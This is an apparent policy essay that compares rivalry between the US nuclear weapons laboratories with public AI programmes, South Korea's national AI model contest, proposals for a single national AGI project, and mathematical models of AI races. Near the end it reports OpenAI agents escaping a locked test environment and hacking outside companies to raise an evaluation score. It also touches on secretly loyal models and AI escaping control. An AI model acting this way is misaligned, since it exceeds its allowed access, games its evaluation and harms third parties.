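Neither laboratory's director opposed the new warhead, just as their predecessors had not supported President Carter's test ban in 1978. The laboratories competed over whose design was better, leaving Congress and outside scientists to judge whether the country needed a new warhead. The contest also created support for another. On the day Livermore won, Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, the state that is home to Los Alamos, called for a second competition.

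### What the National Academies recommended

Congress then asked the National Academies to study both peer review and design competition. The committee concluded in 2015 that peer review was "healthy and robust" but design competition was not.

Its recommendations on review were modest. It said that Los Alamos and Livermore should write short guidance on when a review is necessary and how to conduct it, because they had none for reviews other than the major formal ones, and that Sandia should use more outside reviewers. It also recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design teams that use different methods. In any future contest, it said, the NNSA should publish its requirements and selection criteria in advance, and let the laboratories criticise each other's work and respond before the customer sees it.

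In some of the committee's examples of successful review, an outsider's perspective seems to have mattered at least as much as competition, which complicates the committee's case for rivalry. Sandia's reviewers missed a mathematical error in a safety signal, and the person who caught it came from Britain's weapons laboratory and had not worked on weapons systems. When Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how fast plutonium ages, someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested the method that both adopted.

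The committee also looked for cases in which peer review had missed a problem and found no clear ones. This is weak evidence that review works, because without nuclear tests a missed flaw may never be discovered. Many of the examples also came from the laboratories themselves.

The committee's boldest recommendation was to resume full design competitions, perhaps every five years. A few dozen people at the laboratories would design a nuclear device, build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion, with the clear understanding that it would never enter the stockpile. The committee worried that the number of staff with practical experience of weapons design and nuclear testing would fall to zero "in the next decade or so", a period that has now mostly passed.

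The committee's two chairs, Paul Peercy and Jill Dahlburg, defended this idea before a House subcommittee in January 2016 (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA*, 2016). Dahlburg compared it to learning to cook, which people do better beside a cook than from a recipe. Jim Cooper, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was unconvinced and asked, "How do you make it real without it being real?" He noted that the committee had not considered how other countries would react to American prototypes. The chairs acknowledged that some of the report's outside reviewers had not fully supported its conclusions.

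Peercy argued that the country needed prototypes because the two laboratories' models give different results and nobody knows which is right. A prototype can show whether a factory can build a design and whether its non-nuclear parts work together. But it can only partly settle a disagreement about what happens in a nuclear explosion, because it is tested without one. The case for prototypes as training is stronger than the case for using them to settle disagreements.

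### Would one laboratory be enough?

The main argument for merging the laboratories is that it would save money. In 2005 an Energy Department task force led by David Overskei proposed consolidating the weapons plants, and Congress discussed its ideas for years. Washington Monthly reports that the task force took no position on merging the two design laboratories but that some members privately favoured it. A merger would almost certainly have closed Livermore, the smaller of the two.

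It would have saved money on buildings and on guarding plutonium. It would also have made it easier to employ fewer weapons scientists, and so to spend less on projects meant mainly to keep them busy. This argument is serious when nobody is ordering new warheads, because a laboratory without enough work will look for some. Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council suspected both laboratories of doing this during the replacement warhead contest.

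The government later got some of the savings without a merger. By 2012 the NNSA had moved the nuclear material that needs the heaviest guard out of Livermore but kept the designers there. Closing Livermore also would not have saved its whole budget, because 18 percent of it in 2013 came from other federal agencies, which would have had to move their work elsewhere.

Defenders of keeping two laboratories argue that it improves peer review, since two teams inside a merged laboratory would probably share more blind spots. In the worked example, if the teams' blind spots overlapped completely, one flaw in ten would get through, the same as with a single reviewer. Competitors can also help outsiders learn about a project's problems. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told Washington Monthly that to learn what was wrong with a big Livermore project he would ask people at Los Alamos, and vice versa.

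Neither side has estimated the cost of a missed flaw, so the arithmetic cannot show that a second laboratory is worth its cost. It does suggest that the money should go to people who think differently and have access to the same data. British scientists and other outsiders could provide some of that, but they do not maintain a complete set of American codes and models. Overskei himself later served on the National Academies committee that recommended keeping both design teams.

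### Who does what in 2025 and 2026

Los Alamos is responsible for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 missile warheads, and Livermore for the W80, the W87 and the B83 bomb. Los Alamos designed the W80, but officials gave its refurbishment to Livermore in 2001. It was the first weapon to move to the laboratory that had not designed it. Livermore's staff had to study it thoroughly while Los Alamos reviewed their work.

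Both laboratories are busy again with warhead work. Los Alamos is working on the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, and the B61-13, a new version of its B61 bomb. Livermore is adapting the W80 for new cruise missiles and developing the W87-1, which will replace Los Alamos's W78 on land-based missiles. The W87-1 will be the first American warhead since the end of the Cold War to be made entirely of new parts.

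Livermore's W87-1 warhead also depends on Los Alamos, which will supply its detonators and plutonium cores. Weapons work is a growing share of what Los Alamos does. It accounts for 84 percent of the budget the laboratory requested for fiscal year 2026, according to NukeWatch's *Press Releases* (2025). If the Los Alamos plutonium building shuts again, as it did in 2013, the W87-1 will be delayed.

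## Public AI laboratories: proposals and programmes

The government owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, and companies do not compete with them. In AI, companies build the most capable systems and the government is mostly a customer. People who want public AI propose setting up a public effort alongside the private one, so they usually have in mind rivalry with industry, and seldom rivalry between two public laboratories.

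### The case for public AI

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, published in September 2024, argues for public AI in the United States. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, wrote it with Alex Pascal, who spent seven years working at the White House. They were answering technology executives' frequent claim that the country needs its biggest AI companies, with as little regulation as possible, to stay ahead of China.

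Sitaraman and Pascal use "public AI" to mean two policies. The government would own and run part of the AI supply chain, which they divide into hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. It would also regulate the companies in that chain much as it once regulated railways. A railway that owned a coal company could refuse to carry a competitor's coal, so the law kept the two businesses apart. Sitaraman and Pascal would separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers in the same way.

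The public part would consist mainly of government data centres, public data prepared for training models, and many more AI specialists on the government payroll. Proponents want it mainly for independence from suppliers. A government with only one or two suppliers has to accept their prices, and a supplier might withhold a service over a political disagreement. Proponents cite Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite network and acknowledged withholding service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. They argue that companies would have to offer better terms if the government could do the work itself.

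The Navy had that kind of bargaining power over the W88 and may have used it to turn down the safer design, so a choice of suppliers helps only if the customer judges well. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that a government with its own experts will judge private offers better. The X-ray laser dispute supports this, because George Keyworth, a physicist, was better placed than other officials to discount Edward Teller's promises.

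They also expect public AI to take on unprofitable work, such as improving veterans' benefits. They include AI safety research because they think companies badly under-invest in it. They argue that the government needs its own computing for this research, so that public employees and independent scientists could build and test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

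Their most ambitious claim is that if AI turns out to be dangerous, public employees in a closed, classified facility should encounter it first, rather than company engineers under pressure to release a product. Congress and the press could hold those employees to account, and the government has decades of experience guarding dangerous materials and secrets.

A classified AI laboratory would be hard to hold accountable. Congress supervised Livermore, but secrecy kept most outsiders from checking its X-ray laser data. The government's experience with dangerous materials includes the long shutdown of the Los Alamos plutonium building. Guarding plutonium from thieves and handling it safely are different skills, and a public AI laboratory would need to be good at both security and safety.

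### What Lockwood objects to

Glenn Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* annotates the Vanderbilt paper almost line by line. The post is bad-tempered, and Lockwood admits that he is neither an AI expert nor a policy specialist, but he has worked on both the private and public sides, now in the AI infrastructure business and previously on government supercomputers as a contractor's employee.

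Lockwood thinks hiring is the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood replies that no such staff exists in AI. He says the government would have to pay some employees more than the president earns to match the companies. Even then, he argues, ambitious people would not want to work in a slow bureaucracy where nobody can get rid of a bad colleague, and anyone the government trained would soon get better offers.

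Bradbury also struggled to recruit theoreticians after the war, but no company was hiring hydrogen bomb designers. AI companies are trying to hire the same people a public AI laboratory would need, so Lockwood's objection is stronger than the one Bradbury and Gordon Dean raised against Livermore.

Lockwood argues that Sitaraman and Pascal confuse AI applications with the infrastructure they run on. A tool for veterans' benefits might be cheap, but the data centres and models it runs on cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He says building a parallel set so that the government can train its own frontier models "just makes no sense". He also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget, since leaving chips idle loses a great deal of money every day.

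Third, he complains that the authors overlook what the government already does. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have paid for national supercomputers for decades, working through contractors and technology companies, without making their own chips or writing all their own software. Much of the software behind modern AI is open source, so government scientists can already help develop it. He thinks officials will have to work with AI companies on safety anyway, because those companies own the models that matter.

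Sitaraman and Pascal had anticipated some of this in a section on their critics. They wrote that a public effort would complement private investment, and that the government has managed similar projects before, in the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the development of the internet. They called the need to hire many technical people "a feature, not a bug", arguing that the government has relied on contractors for too long. Lockwood responds to the historical examples by arguing that the government innovates where there is no commercial interest, and AI is already a commercial product.

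He is less convincing about contractors. One of his examples of a successful partnership is the consortium that ran Los Alamos from 2006, which was in charge when the criticality engineers left. The contract arrangement also weakens his point about pay. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore have never been ordinary civil servants, because the University of California, and later the consortia, employed them. A public AI laboratory run this way could pay more than a government department, but it would be less public than Sitaraman and Pascal want, since they blame outsourcing for the government's loss of knowledge.

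Lockwood's reassurance about safety is his weakest argument. He writes that nobody he knows in the industry plans to release a superintelligent system without testing it. This covers only the plans of people he knows, and it does not address what a company might do when a competitor is about to release first.

### Four kinds of public AI

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, survey programmes under nine governments, from Singapore to the European Union. Their definition of public AI is looser than the 2024 paper's. It covers any government effort to develop chips, computing, models or applications, including one that pays companies to do all the work. They sort the programmes into four approaches, though one country may use several.

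| Approach | Who does the work | Example | Consequence, according to Sitaraman and Parek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Private companies | IndiaAI, which supports start-ups | Fast, but increases dependence on a few firms |
| Networked collaboration | Universities and non-profit institutes with public money | Canada's AI institutes; Empire AI in New York State | Trains researchers, but struggles to match industry's scale |
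| State-corporate fusion | Companies that the state owns or strongly influences | China | Lets the state steer the industry directly |
| Public option | The government itself | The 2024 Vanderbilt proposal | Coexists with private suppliers |

Only the last of these would produce a public AI laboratory in the full sense, and it does not require a second laboratory. The survey compares the approaches on criteria such as dependence on private firms, national security and economic inequality. Its criteria do not include whether a programme gives anyone a reason or the means to check somebody else's work, although an outsourced programme with one supplier would differ greatly on this from a public option alongside private industry.

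### What the United States has built

The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot programme, gives scientists and teachers access to computing, data and AI tools. According to Sitaraman and Parek, companies donate most of what it shares. Amazon's cloud business provides computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given access to their models. Sitaraman and Pascal had complained a year earlier that the programme was small and not truly public. It helps researchers who could not otherwise afford the equipment, but it does not build frontier models.

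The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, has larger plans. The president's 2025 budget requested $455 million for FASST, an AI initiative covering science, energy, national security and AI safety. On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform, and to train models for fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

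The mission draws on all 17 of the department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for early projects, among them a shared cloud service and a consortium to build scientific models. It also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading in one important way, because Los Alamos designed and built the bomb itself, while the Genesis Mission started out by training specialised scientific models and relying on companies for the general-purpose ones. $320 million would also be a small sum for a frontier laboratory. The order asked the laboratories to pool their data and tools rather than compete, which is efficient but is the opposite of the decision at Los Alamos and Livermore to keep separate codes.

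The weapons laboratories have also made their own arrangements with AI companies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists from all three weapons laboratories. That summer Livermore offered Anthropic's Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000. These arrangements could weaken peer review. If designers at Los Alamos and Livermore come to rely on the same company's model to look for mistakes, they will tend to miss the same ones, even if their physics codes stay separate.

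President Trump has also floated an "AI Force", but it is still only an idea. The federal programmes described here were not set up to train frontier models or to compete with one another. Some people want to go much further, with a single national AI project that would concentrate the work instead of dividing it.

### South Korea's contest

The closest current equivalent of a design competition is in South Korea, where the government funds several teams to build a national AI model and eliminates the weakest in rounds. The teams are companies rather than public laboratories, but the state supplies the computing, writes the rules and chooses the winners. The science ministry launched the project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

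Five consortia started, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, according to Digital Today. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. It had planned to keep four teams, so it invited others to apply for the empty place, including the two it had just eliminated, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Critics objected that the government was changing the rules during the contest. The start-up Motif Technologies won the place.

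The second round ended on 18 August 2026 with a surprise. Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure from an independent testing company. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. The ministry acknowledged that Motif's was the best model from any country except the United States and China, and then eliminated Motif. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives the scoring:

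| Part of the assessment | Points available | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert assessment | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User evaluation | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

A different team came first in each part. Users had the fewest points to award, but their scores differed most between teams, so their opinions could offset a clear lead on the benchmarks.

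Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister who announced the result, said Motif had done somewhat worse on usability and practical application. The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum. Motif had joined months after the others, so it had had less time to find customers. Livermore needed five years to get the Polaris warhead, and it might not have lasted if the AEC had scored it in 1954 on how many of its weapons the services were already using.

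### Motif's objection

Motif filed a formal objection later that month. It asked the ministry for the detailed scores and the experts' reasons, and asked whether the user tests had hidden which company made each model. It said it was not trying to reverse the decision or go on to the third round. It also complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points, as Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. That complaint is weak, because the index counted for 25 of the 100 points, so a 16-point lead on it is worth four points in the total.

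The request for the scores was more reasonable. The ministry published the highest and average marks for each part but withheld the teams' individual results, saying that disclosure might harm the companies. It defended the criteria, saying that the teams had agreed to them and the government had announced them. The National Academies committee had advised the NNSA to publish its criteria before a contest, and the Korean ministry did that. But losing teams that cannot see the scores cannot tell whether the judges applied the criteria fairly, or learn much from losing.

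Some observers suspected that teams had tuned their models to score well on the index without making them more useful, a practice known as benchmaxxing. Artificial Analysis investigated at the ministry's request and found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. At the same briefing, Ryu said the votes of a panel of ordinary citizens, which counted for 10 points, had not changed which teams were eliminated. About 1,400 people applied for the panel, officials drew 200 at random, and 185 took part.

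LG's results illustrate how much rankings depend on the test. In the first round it led the benchmarks with 33.6 points out of 40, but by August it had the lowest score of the four on the global index, as 서 (2026) notes in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두*. The two rounds used different mixtures of tests, and the other teams had also improved. Both nuclear laboratories accepted the yield measured in a test, whereas the choice of questions can change which AI model ranks best.

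Korean academics disagreed about the remedy. Several wanted a wider range of benchmarks and precise measures of usability, such as response time and running cost. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed using foreign indices only as a pass mark or limiting them to 20 to 30 percent of the total score, arguing that the national budget would otherwise be spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University was more concerned about the losing companies, and argued that what happened to them over the next six months would show whether the government wanted to build up the industry or just rank companies (서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*).

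### Concentrating the money

By August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was asking whether a competition planned a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI trends change every three to six months. In late September, after reports that the ministry might cancel the final round, he publicly promised that it would go ahead. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, did not accept the explanation that American and Chinese models had moved on. He wrote that they were already advancing when the project began, and that "What was lacking was our strategy."

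In October the government announced a second programme, for frontier models. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, the rest would pay for training data, and participating companies must match the government's money. In the existing contest, each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 processors for six months. Renting them costs about 120 billion won in total, roughly a fortieth of the planned investment.

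Ryu explained the change in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026). The ministry had asked companies and experts whether it could close the gap by adding processors while still dividing resources among competing teams. They agreed that it had to concentrate its resources. Ryu also said that matching the richest American companies was unrealistic, and set the best Chinese models as the target. This supports Lockwood on cost, since a government willing to spend billions still expects to come second or third.

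In the earlier example of Richard Nelson's argument for parallel attempts, each laboratory had a 40 percent chance of success and the second had its own funding. Suppose instead that two teams split a fixed supply of processors, and that having half as many cuts each team's chance to 20 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 percent, slightly worse than the 40 percent from giving everything to one team. In this example, splitting improves the odds only if each half-sized team keeps at least about a 23 percent chance. The threshold is higher if the teams share assumptions.

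South Korea has nearly followed Nelson's advice to choose before the expensive stage, cutting the field from five teams to three, and soon to two, before spending trillions. But the contest will not automatically decide who gets that money. Ryu said that companies outside the contest, including start-ups, must have a fair chance, and that the ministry was considering some incentive for the two finalists. Letting outside companies compete would bring Motif back in, which seems sensible given its scores. It also means the government might pay for a year of competition and then not use what it learned.

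The ministry plans to invite applications for the frontier programme in December, once parliament passes the budget, and to choose who gets the investment around February 2027 (이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). It expects to name the contest's two finalists in the same month. Bae says the two programmes serve different purposes, because industry also needs cheaper, specialised models. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the division will last. If the frontier programme succeeds, he says, companies and public bodies will probably use its model instead (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

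### Was safety scored?

Safety counted for very little in the Korean contest. In the second round, 25 of the benchmark points came from the global index, which combines nine tests of skills such as coding, scientific reasoning and office work. None is mainly a safety test, although one checks how often a model states false facts. The other 15 points came from a benchmark by the National Information Society Agency, a government body. It covers seven areas: safety, mathematics, knowledge, understanding of long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions (Money Today, 2026).

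If the seven areas counted equally, safety was worth about two points out of 100. With gaps this small, two points could matter, but a team would have had more to gain from pleasing users. The judges may also have considered safety elsewhere, since the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. Those qualities may have helped LG stay in the contest despite its low score on the global index.

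Testing outside the contest was also limited. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that South Korea had no procedure for checking AI models before release. Its AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models that were already out. In December 2025 the ministry published what it called its first safety evaluation of a Korean model. The model belonged to Kakao, which was not among the five teams the government had chosen. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that it beat older systems from Meta and Mistral.

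If the Korean contest works like the warhead contests, the companies will work hardest on whatever the third round rewards. In early October the ministry was still discussing the criteria with the three companies it would judge.

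## One government AI project or several

South Korea is concentrating its money because it has too few processors to split among many teams. Some Americans want to go much further and combine the work of the leading AI companies in a single national project. It would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at every kind of intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

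### The call for one project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Two months later SCSP (2025), a Washington think tank, called for government "moonshot" programmes on the same model.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would change around 2026 or 2027, after frightening demonstrations such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own. He expected the leading companies to then merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government effort. He was right about the mood. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and Congress is now considering strict bills, but these would regulate the companies without merging them.

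The main practical argument for centralising is security. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anybody who copies them has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that without government help companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

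The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for a single guarded AI project, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb design to Moscow even though Los Alamos was fenced and remote. Such a project would be harder to steal from than a company office, but all the secrets worth stealing would be in one place.

Some writers doubt that a government takeover is likely or sensible. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that governments depend on steel, computing and jet engines for their military power but buy them rather than produce them. They keep the last few steps of making a bomber secret and leave the rest to industry. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, argued that the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model and that the Apollo programme, which drew on much more of the economy, is a better one.

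A national AI project would also need researchers. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* observes that nearly all of the most prominent ones have moved to a few private companies. Los Alamos could recruit physicists from universities during a war, but a national AI project would have to take over the companies or most of their staff.

### Safeguards for a single project

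Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts and proposes seven safeguards to make a centralised government AI project less dangerous if it happens. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI.

The most important safeguard is probably a board of technical experts with legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or forbid the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff would have to report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever the computing behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. For urgent warnings she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending intelligence to the president, which cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The other safeguards include internal auditors, a separate team to estimate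 the risk of catastrophe, and a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements.

She also wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints rather than just file them, with a representative who speaks for dissenters so they stay anonymous. This could have helped Roy Woodruff, whose director held back his letters about the X-ray laser.

But a dissent channel can only pass on doubts that people inside the project already have. Woodruff himself missed the error in the laser measurements, and it took a rival laboratory to make an independent measurement. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to safety research, which would give a single project some variety, but those teams would still share leaders and probably models.

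### The case for several projects

The most careful comparison of one project with several is Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note for the non-profit institute Forethought. They consider racing, security and power, and conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", though they stress that they are very unsure.

One Western project would have no Western competitor, so it should race less. Hadshar and Davidson think the improvement might be small, because teams inside a single project can race each other and a government could regulate several projects instead of merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. The history of the weapons laboratories gives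 some support to the benefit of examining each other's systems. The benefit from customer demand is doubtful, because a customer can recognise the safer product and still reject it, as the Navy apparently did with the W88.

The larger the American lead over China, the more time the United States has to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. Pooling all the country's computing power in one project might extend that lead, so going faster now would allow more caution later. But China might respond by pooling its own. The American project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive, and leaders who had created it to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

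A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it gives attackers a stronger reason to try to steal its model weights, and to try sooner. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect centralising to improve protection against less capable thieves more than protection against China.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. With several projects, each has the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing by the others. Each also sells its best systems to the public because a competitor will if it doesn't. A single project could keep its best AI for itself and would work closely with the president. Somebody inside could train the models to be secretly loyal to one person, and few outsiders would have the skill to notice. At worst, a small group could seize permanent control of the country. Congress could write checks and balances into the project's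 charter, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them.

Their conclusion depends on several judgments that a reader could reasonably reject, most of which they list themselves. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 percent. Someone who thought it much higher would worry less about dictatorship and more about racing. They assume the government can regulate several companies well enough, although the same government would have to be competent to run one project well. They may also be wrong that China would speed up to match.

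They reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. They are more interested in mixed designs. A central project might do only the expensive initial training and safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or companies might stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

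### How other countries might respond

Both a single national project and a group of companies racing on the nation's behalf would look threatening to the Chinese government. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that people who propose a Manhattan Project for AGI assume rivals would accept permanent inferiority. They warned, in a passage quoted by the technology news site Slashdot, that a push for global control "risks prompting hostile countermeasures". They expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres.

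Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing to it, then the other country has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing is a poor choice even for a government that cares only about its national interest.

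The nuclear record supports the worry that a national AI project could prompt a rival country to speed up its own work. A single Soviet atomic test helped persuade Truman to approve the hydrogen bomb about five months later. An announced national project would be at least as easy to notice as a test, although it might provoke less of a reaction if China already assumes that American companies and the American government are working together, as it may.

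### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical version of the argument about racing. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins.

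The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI works safely, so a care level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its hostility towards that rival. A team with hostility 1 therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with hostility 0 values a rival's success as much as its own.

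In a hypothetical case, two teams have maximum hostility, a maximum capability of 1, and no knowledge of their own or each other's capability. Both start with care of 0.9, and one considers cutting its care by 0.01.

- The cut makes it the winner in about one extra race in a hundred. Winning is worth 0.9 on average, so the gain is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.
- It would have won half the races anyway, and in those it now has an extra 1 percent chance of disaster. The loss is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

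The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its care. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss. This happens when care falls to 0.5, where both equal 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the chance of disaster is then 50 percent. Each team has a 0.5 chance of winning and a 0.5 chance of avoiding disaster, so it can expect 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both had taken complete care, each could have expected 0.5, so the race halves what each can expect.

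The general rule for teams that know nothing about capability is

care = maximum capability ÷ (hostility × number of teams),

up to a limit of 1. More teams make things worse because each expects to win less often, so it bears less of the risk that it adds. With five teams, care falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more, and the table applies them with a maximum capability of 1.

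| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower hostility reduces the risk of disaster in every column. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities increases it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. Two teams with random capabilities are on average a third of the range apart, so at full hostility the leader's average care is a third of the maximum and the chance of disaster is two-thirds.

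Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With a maximum capability of 5 and hostility of 0.5, the formulas give a 3 percent chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, so their model is an argument for a single project. But it assumes that teams take less care only to beat a rival, which makes a lone team perfectly safe. Yet no rival figured in the investigation of Cecil Kelley's death at Los Alamos. The model also has no way for one team to find another's mistakes, so it can estimate the harm rivalry does but not the benefit.

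### What later models changed

In the Oxford model, each team chooses once and cannot react. Real companies can watch each other and change course, and the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have included this in a model.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows with the leader's technology. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see it and stop too. If they find out slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. When each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm wants to change alone) ends in disaster.

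Openness therefore helps in the newer model, whereas it hurt in the Oxford model, because teams learn different things about each other. Knowing how close a rival is gives a team a reason to hurry, but a team can safely slow down if it sees that its rival has done so. Even in the newer model, more openness can sometimes backfire, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

Their September 2026 paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and risk appears only when AI gets ahead of it. The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, meaning that the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

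Suppose that racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year and that safety research moves at half that speed. By the model's formulas, two evenly matched firms earn more from pacing than from racing only if racing carries a disaster risk of about 10 percent a year or more, since (1 − 0.5) × 20 = 10. Anyone else would consider that risk far too high, but these firms count only their own lost profits. Pacing is even harder if companies develop new abilities secretly before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds.

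Other models reach different conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race however large the catastrophe, because the catastrophe would hit all of them alike and staying behind protects nobody. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the Oxford model with a promise by each company to give away much of any enormous profit, which makes losing the race less painful. These results depend too heavily on their assumptions to settle how many projects a country should have. They are more useful for identifying questions, such as whether rivals can see each other slow down.

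### The pacing debate of 2026

In 2026 AI companies began asking for help to slow down. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training its models.

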